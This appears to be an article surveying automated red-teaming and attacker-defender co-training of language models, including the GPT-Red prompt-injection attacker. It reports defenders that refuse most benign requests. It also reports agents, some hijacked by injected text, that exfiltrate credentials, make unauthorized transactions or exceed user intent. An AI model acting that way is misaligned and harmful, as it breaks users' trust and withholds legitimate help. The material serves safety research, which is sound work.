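The weight on the last term is γ. If the attacker maximised this reward with a KL penalty, the optimum would contain an extra factor of d(x) raised to the power γ/(βn), where d(x) is the defender's probability for the text and n is its length in tokens. The defender would thus act as a second reference. Dividing by length removes most of the bias against long prompts. (Hardy and colleagues actually train on ranked pairs of attacks, so the formula is only a guide.)

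The main test used Llama 3.1 8B without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Lower log perplexity means the defender assigns the text a higher probability.

| Attacker | Mean log perplexity | Unsafe continuations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.07 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuned on prompts from a toxicity dataset | 3.53 | 7.4 |
| ASTPrompter, with γ at 0.25 | 3.67 | 39.0 |
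| Human-written attacks | 4.28 | 3.0 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier trained attacker | 4.42 | 5.7 |

ASTPrompter succeeded more than five times as often as the next best attacker, with text that was nearly as likely per token as ordinary output. Perplexity is measured per token, so small differences compound over a passage. A gap of 0.6 from the untrained model makes a 20-token passage about 160,000 times less likely. AdvPrompter's text would be about three million times less likely than ASTPrompter's.

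Changing γ to give unsafe text more weight in the reward lowered the likelihood of the attack text. Within each method, however, likelier attacks worked more often. Both can be true because an attacker that ignores likelihood can drift into strange text that gains a little reward, even though likelier attacks would have worked as well or better.

The trained attackers mostly steered conversations towards politics, sex and profanity. A model trained on web text will encounter these triggers often, which makes them common hard cases. The Reddit conversations may have pushed the attackers in this direction as much as the likelihood term did. Some of the elicited text was seriously harmful, including sexual violence and hostility towards Muslims, but the classifier's score measures only its confidence that text is unsafe, not the severity of the harm.

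Hardy and colleagues also trained a small model, GPT-2, to prefer an untrained model's text to the attacker's. In two tests, the average unsafety of GPT-2's own text fell from 0.082 to 0.046 and from 0.160 to 0.076. The unsafety of whole exchanges fell by a much smaller proportion, from 0.239 to 0.204 and from 0.494 to 0.436, presumably because the attacker's half was as unsafe as before.

Rewarding likelihood makes it more probable that a discovered failure matters in ordinary use, but it can penalize severe failures with unusual triggers. For example, suppose γ is 0.25 and, for simplicity, there is a single unsafety score. An attack with a score of 1 and an average log-probability of −6 per token gets a reward of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A milder attack with a score of 0.3 and an average log-probability of −3 per token gets 0.3 − 0.75 = −0.45, so training favors the milder attack.

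## What happens when attacker and defender language models train together?

Most of the attackers described so far trained against a fixed defender. In co-training the defender learns too, so an attack that works early on may stop working later. A defender can also resist every attack by refusing every request. For example, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that latent adversarial training, an existing defence, cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B from 25.9% to 2.3%. The model then answered only 0.4% of a set of harmless questions, down from 92.4%.

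Three recent systems train both sides and try to avoid this outcome. All three start from lists of harmful and benign requests, called seeds. They differ in whether the attacker and defender share a model, how their rewards relate, and when each one learns.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the system that Liu and colleagues built, uses a single language model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. One round goes as follows:

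1. The system draws a seed. A harmful one might ask for a program that deletes government files, and a benign one for a program that reads public government files.
2. The model, as attacker, rewrites half of the seeds. It tries to make harmful requests stealthier and benign requests more suspicious-looking. The other half go to the defender unchanged.
3. The model, as defender, answers the prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
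4. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

The defender gains points for a harmless response and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's total, which makes the game zero-sum. If each part is worth one point, the defender's rewards are:

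| Defender's response | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +2 | 0 |
| Harmless answer | 0 | +2 |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0 |

On an even mix of harmful and benign prompts, a defender that refused everything would average 1 point, while one that refused only the harmful prompts would average 2. The attacker also scores higher when the defender refuses a benign prompt than when it answers helpfully. The attacker therefore learns to write harmless requests that look dangerous, which gives the defender practice at recognising them.

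Two smaller rewards are not part of this zero-sum game. One is for following the required format. The other goes to the attacker when its rewritten prompt keeps the seed's class, harmful or benign.

The training algorithm is closely related to GRPO, with a KL penalty of weight 0.01 towards the initial model. It normalises the rewards of the two roles separately, which Liu and colleagues found critical for a model that learns from opposite rewards. The full version also mixes in supervised training on the model's own answers to benign prompts. Without this supervised training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B became worse at conversation, and its win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, fell from 33.4% to 20.7%. The rate was 34.9% when the supervised training was included.

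The rewards alone didn't always prevent excessive refusal. When Llama-3.1-8B trained without private reasoning before each answer, it refused 47.2% of benign prompts that looked like attacks. Private reasoning reduced this to 14.8%, and adding supervised training reduced it to 6.4%.

Sharing one set of parameters between the attacker and defender saves memory, but behavior from one role can carry over to the other. In a sample of Llama's attack attempts, 25% were refusals to write an attack. The Qwen models almost never refused.

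### A guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues support their design with a theorem about a simplified game. The judge gives a score r of −1 to an unsafe response, 0 to a refusal, and 0 or more to any other safe response. The problem is

minimise over q the maximum over π of E[r(x, y)]

where the attacker draws a prompt x from its distribution q, and the defender answers with a response y according to its policy π. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The theorem states that at any such equilibrium the defender responds safely to every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker never writes.

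The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that, at equilibrium, the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt x₀.
2. The attacker could write x₀ every time, for an expected score of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the expected score is already −1.
3. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would raise the score to 0.
4. The defender can therefore gain by changing its strategy, so this was not an equilibrium.

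Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. They find it encouraging that the defender's responses were almost always harmless by the end of training, but those were responses to the current attacker's prompts. In a separate test, the finished Qwen2.5-7B defender still gave harmful responses to 48.9% of the disguised harmful requests. The proof also relies on changing one player while the other stays fixed, but every update to a shared network changes both.

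The second step requires an attacker that can write any prompt. The real attacker receives a random seed, must preserve the seed's class, and is subject to a KL penalty. Suppose a prompt has a log-probability of −100 under the initial model (for example, 50 tokens averaging −2 each). Writing it every time would incur a penalty of 0.01 × 100 = 1, which on the theorem's scale cancels the whole gain from turning a refusal into an unsafe response. An isolated failure on an unusual prompt could therefore remain at the equilibrium of the penalised game.

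Liu and colleagues treat the format and faithfulness rules as constraints on the players. The guarantee then covers only attackers that obey the rules, and it is only approximate when training enforces the rules with penalties. One constraint forbids the defender from refusing benign requests. This rules out a defender that refuses everything, which the third step of the proof relies on, although they state that the proof carries over unchanged. The proof still works if some permitted defender responds safely to every prompt and answers all the benign ones. That assumes a defender can always tell harmful prompts from benign ones, which is much of what the training is meant to achieve.

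The theorem also treats a response as safe whenever the judge labels it safe. To check that the gains didn't depend on one judge, Liu and colleagues trained a defender with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and kept WildGuard for the tests that needed a classifier. This defender did better on 8 of 11 measures than the one trained with WildGuard. This is good evidence against simple overfitting to the judge, although two classifiers can make the same mistakes.

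The proof also treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, but language models normally sample their responses. For a defender that samples, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0, which does not rule out rare failures. Suppose that on a prompt the equilibrium attacker never writes, the defender scores 0.5 in 99 of 100 responses and −1 in the other. The average is 0.485, so the theorem can allow this failure.

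### Two models whose goals are not opposite

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) present AdvGame, which trains separate attacker and defender models. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that the game should not be zero-sum.

The reason is how they score responses. They prefer the defender to answer a harmful request with a deflection, which withholds the dangerous information and offers something safe and related. They instruct their judge to give a good deflection 8 to 10 points, a flat refusal 3 to 5, and a direct answer or unreadable text 0 to 2. If the attacker's reward were the negative of this score, the attacker would get as much reward for making the defender produce gibberish as for extracting dangerous instructions.

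AdvGame instead rewards the defender for deflecting on harmful seeds and complying on benign ones. It rewards the attacker for getting the opposite response in each case. Gibberish counts against the attacker on both kinds of seed.

This objection doesn't fit Self-RedTeam's rewards very well. If WildGuard labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker gets less reward for causing it than for causing a harmful answer or a mistaken refusal. But the defender would get full reward for answering a benign request with gibberish, which may help explain why conversation suffered without supervised training.

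A round of AdvGame has more steps because its judge compares alternatives:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed.
2. The judge rejects any version that changes the seed's meaning.
3. The defender writes two responses to each remaining prompt.
4. The judge picks the better response to each prompt, by compliance for benign seeds and by deflection for harmful ones.
5. The judge compares the winning responses to the two prompts, using the attacker's criterion, to decide which prompt is the better attack.
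6. Both models learn to prefer the winners.

Paulus and colleagues have language-model judges compare texts because the judges are better at choosing between two texts than at giving consistent scores. A defender that refuses everything loses these comparisons on benign seeds, and even on harmful seeds a flat refusal loses to a deflection.

The learning rule is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a winning response w and a losing response l to prompt x, the defender minimises

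−log σ(β log [π(w|x) π₀(l|x) / (π₀(w|x) π(l|x))])

where π₀ is the initial model, β is 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser than it was at first. It starts at log 2, about 0.69. Once that relative probability has grown by a factor of e²⁰, the loss is about 0.13. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of responses.

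Each model generates text using a moving average of its recent parameters, so that neither faces an opponent that changes too abruptly. This works with DPO because DPO can learn from text that an earlier version of the model wrote.

Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium if the players can choose their probabilities for each prompt and response separately. The defender's best policy for a prompt is then its initial policy multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled, however often the attacker writes that prompt. In practice the attacker still matters because a neural network learns only from the prompts it is trained on. The derivation also assumes that the defender is given the seed the prompt came from, but the real defender receives only the prompt.

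This equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose the initial model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 90% of the time, and the only other possible answer gets one more point of reward. With β at 0.1, the equilibrium defender still gives the harmful answer about 0.04% of the time.

### Training the attacker first

AdvGRPO, a co-training method by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, first trains an attacker against a frozen GPT-4.1, then against a Qwen2.5-7B defender that also learns. In the second stage, the two models take turns training, ten updates at a time. The attacker gets a head start because resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. When both models start untrained, the defender quickly dominates and has little left to learn from.

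GPT-4.1 judges each response to an attack on three scales from 0 to 10: how well it matches the harmful goal (a), how harmful it is (c), and how detailed it is (d). The attacker's score for the response is

a(c + d)/200

and the defender gets 1 minus this. A response that scores 10 on all three scales earns the attacker a full point, and a refusal earns it almost nothing. A detailed, harmless response would still earn it half a point if the judge considered the response fully on topic. This reward may therefore favour refusals over AdvGame's kind of deflection.

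To discourage blanket refusal, AdvGRPO makes half of each defender batch benign requests, scored as a × d/100. A refusal has little relevance or detail, so it scores close to 0. The defender receives these requests unaltered, whereas the attackers in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame also disguise benign requests. AdvGRPO's defender therefore gets no deliberate practice with harmless requests that resemble attacks. It also gets no reward for answering an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because the judge might otherwise score such answers too highly.

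AdvGRPO scores the attacker's prompts for success and quality. It normalises each score within a group of attacks, adds the two with chosen weights, and normalises the result across the batch. This procedure is called group reward-decoupled policy optimization (GDPO). Adding the raw scores would let the more variable one dominate. If success varied ten times as much as quality within a group, quality would hardly affect the update.

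### The defenders compared

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the three systems with Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. Four of the tests measure attack success, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful response. HarmBench here uses attacks that existing methods generated against other models. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised with tactics taken from real conversations. DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts tell the model to adopt a persona without restrictions, and WildGuardTest is another collection of harmful prompts. The last two columns give the share of benign but suspicious-looking prompts that the defender refused.

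| Defender | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) | WildGuardTest (%) | Benign refused, WildJailbreak (%) | Benign refused, XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 1.6 | 17.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 18.8 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
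| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 11.2 | 6.4 |

The rows are not directly comparable because Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper. In that paper, the same base model scored 31.6% on HarmBench and 69.6% on WildJailbreak and refused 17.6% of XSTest's benign prompts. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame therefore barely changed refusals on XSTest, and AdvGRPO's apparent advantage there comes from the difference in measurement.

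A fairer comparison is the proportional fall from each system's own baseline. On HarmBench, attack success fell by 47% for Self-RedTeam, 85% for AdvGame and 75% for AdvGRPO with the larger attacker. On WildJailbreak, it fell by 41%, 88% and 75%. AdvGame still had the largest falls, but it had other advantages. It trained on 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, while Self-RedTeam used four GPUs of the same type for about three hours. AdvGame and Self-RedTeam also took their harmful seeds from WildJailbreak, whereas AdvGRPO took its harmful goals from AdvBench.

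AdvGame did less well on Llama-3.1-8B. In Paulus and colleagues' tests, it cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but refusals of the benign prompts rose from 1.2% to 30.1%. Attack success on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%.

### How much the attacker's learning adds

A defender might benefit from co-training just because it sees disguised requests, even if the attacker never improves. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of prompts. The results for Qwen2.5-7B depended heavily on whether the model also had supervised training.

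| Training | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | Benign refused, WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 13.2 | 59.4 | 1.5 |
| Self-play | 7.6 | 31.8 | 6.0 |
| Fixed prompts, with supervised training | 15.9 | 56.6 | 0.8 |
| Self-play, with supervised training | 16.1 | 48.9 | 2.1 |

Self-play alone was clearly safer than fixed prompts alone, though it refused more benign requests. With supervised training, its safety advantage shrank on WildJailbreak and disappeared on HarmBench. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, self-play remained safer on both tests, scoring 6.4% against 8.4% on HarmBench and 37.2% against 50.5% on WildJailbreak (lower is safer).

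The fixed prompts were apparently the undisguised seeds, and self-play also had 50% more training examples. A fairer test would give the fixed-prompt defender an equal number of disguised requests from an attacker that doesn't learn.

AdvGame's ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, come closer to this. One freezes the attacker, so it keeps writing new prompts but never improves.

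| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge gives scores instead of comparing | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

On these benchmarks, most of the benefit comes from practising on disguised requests. Training against a frozen attacker produced almost all of the improvement on HarmBench and more than 80% of it on the other two tests. Training the attacker too roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak, a worthwhile gain, but the judge's method and the moving average mattered more.

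Bullwinkel and colleagues ran similar ablations of AdvGRPO, with three runs of each version. The figures are means and standard deviations.

| Version of AdvGRPO | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | DAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Scores added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| Turns of one update instead of ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
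| No head start for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

The full system had the lowest average in every column, but with three runs, most of these gaps could be due to chance. The head start seems to help, and results on WildJailbreak varied far more without it. Every version refused between 3% and 5% of XSTest's benign prompts.

### The disagreement over GRPO

Paulus and colleagues also tried GRPO in AdvGame and found that the rewards fluctuated strongly and ended lower than with DPO. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that GRPO can be stable and effective for co-training, but the two groups are partly measuring different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that the rewards fluctuated until about step 500, and their main evidence of stability is that the defender remained helpful on benign prompts in every run.

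The resulting defenders performed similarly. With a 7B attacker, AdvGRPO reduced attack success to 43% of its baseline on HarmBench and 37% on WildJailbreak. AdvGame's GRPO version reduced it to 47% and 32%. Paulus and colleagues saw this level of performance as a failure because their DPO version did much better.

In AdvGame, GRPO training on Llama cut attack success to below 2% on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but it made the defender badly over-cautious, refusing 54.4% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues co-trained only a Qwen defender, so their results don't show whether AdvGRPO would avoid this problem on Llama.

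The two algorithms also need different sampling. The moving average that helped DPO made GRPO much worse, raising attack success on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%. GRPO seems to need text from the current model, which leaves it more exposed to sudden changes in the opponent. AdvGRPO's defender faces a fixed attacker for ten updates at a time, but these long turns can't be essential, since switching after every update worked nearly as well. AdvGRPO's richer rewards, stronger judge or KL penalties may explain its smoother training, but no experiment isolates them from the other differences between the systems. Paulus and colleagues say that better settings and rewards might improve GRPO.

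### Why a stronger attacker can help

In AdvGRPO, training with a 14B attacker instead of a 7B one cut attack success on the defender from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. Each attacker size was run only once, and refusals of WildJailbreak's benign prompts rose from 4.4% to 11.2%, so some of the extra safety may come from refusing more prompts in general. But the benefits of giving the attacker a head start in AdvGRPO and of letting it learn in AdvGame also suggest that a stronger attacker trains a better defender. Paulus and colleagues also attribute Llama's excessive refusals to a weak attacker that couldn't write enough convincing benign prompts that looked like attacks.

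A stronger attacker can supply more genuine failures to learn from, because it writes new prompts and the judge evaluates each response afresh. A larger generator helped GAS-DRO for a similar reason. By contrast, when DRO used an adversary that reweighted existing examples, giving it more freedom often produced a worse classifier, probably because the adversary was better at singling out mislabelled examples.

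A defender trained with GRPO also needs attacks that sometimes work. Suppose the judge gives only pass or fail, and the defender writes eight responses to comparable attacks. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, about 8% of groups contain both harmful and safe responses. The rest give the defender almost no training signal because all the responses in a group get the same reward. If the chance is 50%, over 99% of groups contain both. AdvGRPO's graded scores soften this effect, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give the same explanation for the value of a head start. A DRO classifier doesn't have this problem because it can learn from the loss on a single example.

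A "stronger" adversary also means different things in the two settings. In the DRO experiment with extra adversary steps, the adversary updated too fast for the classifier to keep up. AdvGRPO's larger attacker is more capable, but it gets the same number of updates as the defender and a KL penalty still constrains it. None of the three systems gave the attacker many more updates than the defender, and doing so might well destabilise them too.

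A stronger attacker would presumably also be better at exploiting the judge's errors. When Paulus and colleagues replaced their 32B judge with a 7B one, rewards rose during training, which they took as a sign that the models might be exploiting the weaker judge.

In all three systems, the attacker gets stronger mainly by getting better at rewording harmful requests. The requests come from a fixed list, and the reward gives the attacker no incentive to look for kinds of harm outside it.

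## Does joint training work at large scale on agents that use tools?

The experiments in the previous section trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and used attackers that reworded requests to a chatbot. GPT-Red, the attacker that Wallace and colleagues built at OpenAI, mainly targets agents, language models that can search the web, read email, edit files and run commands. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest safety training run that any developer has described publicly. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a model family it released in July 2026.

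GPT-5.6 and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, resist these attacks far better than earlier OpenAI models. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from training attacker and defender together, because GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction that someone writes to make a model act against the wishes of its developer or user. In a direct injection, the user writes the instruction, for example to get a chatbot to reveal a code that its developer told it to keep secret. In an indirect injection, someone else attacks the user by putting the instruction in material that an agent reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or a file.

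OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy. System and developer messages outrank the user's, and text returned by a tool ranks lowest. If a web page contains an instruction, the agent should ignore it and continue its task. This is hard to learn because the agent still has to read the page closely enough to use its contents.

GPT-Red's goals in training included stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting directories. The Hacker News (2026) lists others from OpenAI's published examples, including fraudulent payment instructions and the disabling of two-factor authentication. Most of these would be severe failures in real use, and the user might not notice them. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, an earlier OpenAI model uploaded a file of credentials to an outside server and then correctly answered the user's question about a company's accounts.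 A judge that looked only at the final answer would have counted the run as a success.

### What the attacker can change

Wallace and colleagues restrict GPT-Red to editing what an outsider might plausibly control. It can edit one tool response, such as a search result or the body of an email, or a few files with no special authority. This excludes privileged files, such as the one where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent.

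GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where its attack will go. It can try a limited number of attacks on the defender. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, and it often sees the probabilities of the defender's tokens. The threat model tightly limits what GPT-Red can change but gives it information that few real attackers would have.

Most of the scenarios started out as ordinary training tasks, such as researching a question online, managing a calendar or fixing software. Wallace and colleagues turned them into attack scenarios by letting GPT-Red edit one part. The defender therefore practises resisting attacks during the kind of work it will do for users. One round goes as follows:

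1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tests it on the defender and revises it until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and a rejected attack earns no reward.
4. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
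5. Programs or language-model judges check whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The system discards the defender's responses from step 2, so the defender learns only from the final attack. The testing in that step makes attacks considerably stronger. In an experiment with an attacker that did no learning, successive revisions of an attack succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage was largest when the attacker had many attempts.

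On agent tasks, the rewards are usually asymmetric. The attacker is rewarded if a valid attack reaches the goal, while the defender must both ignore the attack and complete the user's task. If the defender ignores the attack but fails the task, neither side succeeds. The attacker therefore gains nothing by merely derailing the agent, and giving up at the first suspicious sentence is a poor strategy for the defender. Paulus and colleagues abandoned the zero-sum game for a similar reason. By contrast, in the chat tasks, where a program checks whether the defender kept to a rule, one side's gain is often the other's loss.

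GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, though less than on prompt injection. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce content that its developer forbids. GPT-Red's reward for a jailbreak depends on how close the model's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. This is one of the few rewards in automated red-teaming that measure severity as well as success.

### Which models trained together

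OpenAI calls its method self-play, but not all the models involved were learning at the same time.

In the controlled experiments, the attacker and defender did both learn throughout. The attacker started from an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The experiments used chat tasks with direct injections and no tool-using agents.

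The full GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained on all the scenarios against a varied population of defenders. Wallace and colleagues describe these defenders as learning alongside GPT-Red, but also say the population included past models up to GPT-5.5. They don't say whether these past models kept learning or stayed fixed.

OpenAI says in its GPT-Red announcement that it used the attacker to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red had finished training. GPT-5.6 therefore trained against a very capable attacker that was no longer adapting.

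The attacker and the production models do take turns training over a longer period. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2 (according to the paper) or GPT-5.3 (according to the announcement), and GPT-Red then trained against models from that series. This resembles the alternating turns in AdvGRPO, except that each turn ends with a product release. The practice was under way by December 2025, when OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the company's browser agent.

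### Whether the attacker needs to learn

The controlled experiments compared defenders each trained against one of three attackers: a fixed model that wrote attacks from instructions alone, a fixed model that could also test and revise its attacks, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct injections it hadn't seen in training. This agrees with AdvGame, where letting the attacker learn roughly halved the remaining failures on one benchmark.

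However, neither of the fixed attackers had been trained to attack, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a well-trained attacker from the benefit of one that learns at the same time as the defender. Separating them would require a defender trained against an attacker that had finished learning beforehand, which is roughly how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6.

There is some evidence that learning together at least produces a better attacker. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender and report, without giving figures, that these did well mainly against that defender. Attackers from self-play seemed to keep their old skills as they gained new ones, since later versions were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. During the run, the attack success rate dropped when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the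 attacker found another. Simple attacks appeared before more elaborate ones. A single defender was often not enough to keep the attacks varied, which is one reason for using a population.

Joint training seems useful for making the attacker. It is still an open question whether the production model would gain more from training jointly with the attacker than from training on the finished attacker's output.

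### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, Wallace and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. They replaced the human attacks with new ones that GPT-Red wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

Part of that lead comes from testing and revising attacks rather than from self-play. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it could not test its attacks and much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it may have trained against GPT-5.1, since its training used a range of past models. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red would miss.

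GPT-5.5 is the more informative comparison because GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5. In another test, both models tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-Red also broke some of the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stopped making progress. So the extra training mainly helped GPT-Red find failures that a capable attacker would have trouble finding without it.

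GPT-Red also attacked a live system, an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. Its attacks worked on the real agent, which cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The damage was trivial, but an agent with access to a company's accounts might be manipulated in the same way.

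### How robust GPT-5.6 became

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, new datasets and coding tasks, all kept out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| New search for indirect injections | GPT-Red | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Saved attacks from the 2025 competition | People | None succeeded |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | An attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

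For the first test, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked over several trials. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half and faced the stronger half in the test. They also kept one dataset from each area of work out of training, along with the whole area of agentic coding. Resistance on all of these rose during training, so practice on weak attacks does carry over to stronger ones and to unfamiliar tasks. But it carried over only partly, because GPT-5.6 still failed on at least 11% of the attacks in every category and on nearly half in the worst. (Some of these failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from reaching 100% on some tests.)

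The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because people wrote those attacks for older models, and an attack that works on one model often fails on another. When Wallace and colleagues took successful attacks from an early training run and tried them on other defenders, many failed.

The new search is a harder test because it looks for weaknesses in each model separately. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every release from GPT-5.3 onwards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports final success rates of 3.77% against Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol failed about 0.05% of the time on direct injections.

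These figures are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. The chance of at least one success also grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 44% of the time. That figure is too high because the chances vary between tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* makes the same point about hundreds or thousands of attempts. However, the test leaves out OpenAI's product safeguards, which would stop some of the attacks.

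The most striking result, the rise from 5.2% to 95.9%, is for a class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had already discovered. It shows that OpenAI can fix a known weakness almost completely, but it is weaker evidence about weaknesses that nobody has found. Five of the six collections of direct attacks in that comparison came from OpenAI's own attackers.

GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and Wallace and colleagues don't compare it with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The closest substitute is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. On an older test of injections through search and function calls, resistance rose from 69.7% for GPT-5.4 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, Sol did no better than GPT-5.5. A model that was simply more careful should have improved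 on both. GPT-Red has had little training on multi-turn attacks or jailbreaks, so the pattern fits the view that its attacks caused much of the gain. It also suggests that the gain doesn't spread very far beyond the kinds of attack used in training. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red also needs more training on attacks through images.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and did not become robust by refusing legitimate requests, the main danger in the smaller co-training systems.

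### Unsafe actions without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it, by deleting the wrong file or sending a message that its user never approved. Resistance to prompt injection doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid these mistakes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, although this was still rare. GPT-Red's prompt-injection training wouldn't expose such failures, because the attacker earns its reward by planting malicious text.

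OpenAI separately trains its models not to overwrite users' data. Before GPT-5.6, it relied partly on cautious instructions in the prompt to prevent this, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without those instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but equally good at finishing a task without causing one.

The improvement came with the next model, Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained it to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI then tested Astra on simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. The table gives the share of tests with each kind of bad outcome.

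| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy (%) | Astra, no policy (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy (%) | Astra, with policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate without changing the model. Astra behaved better without the policy than Sol did with it. Adding the policy helped Astra only a little and didn't reduce data exfiltration.

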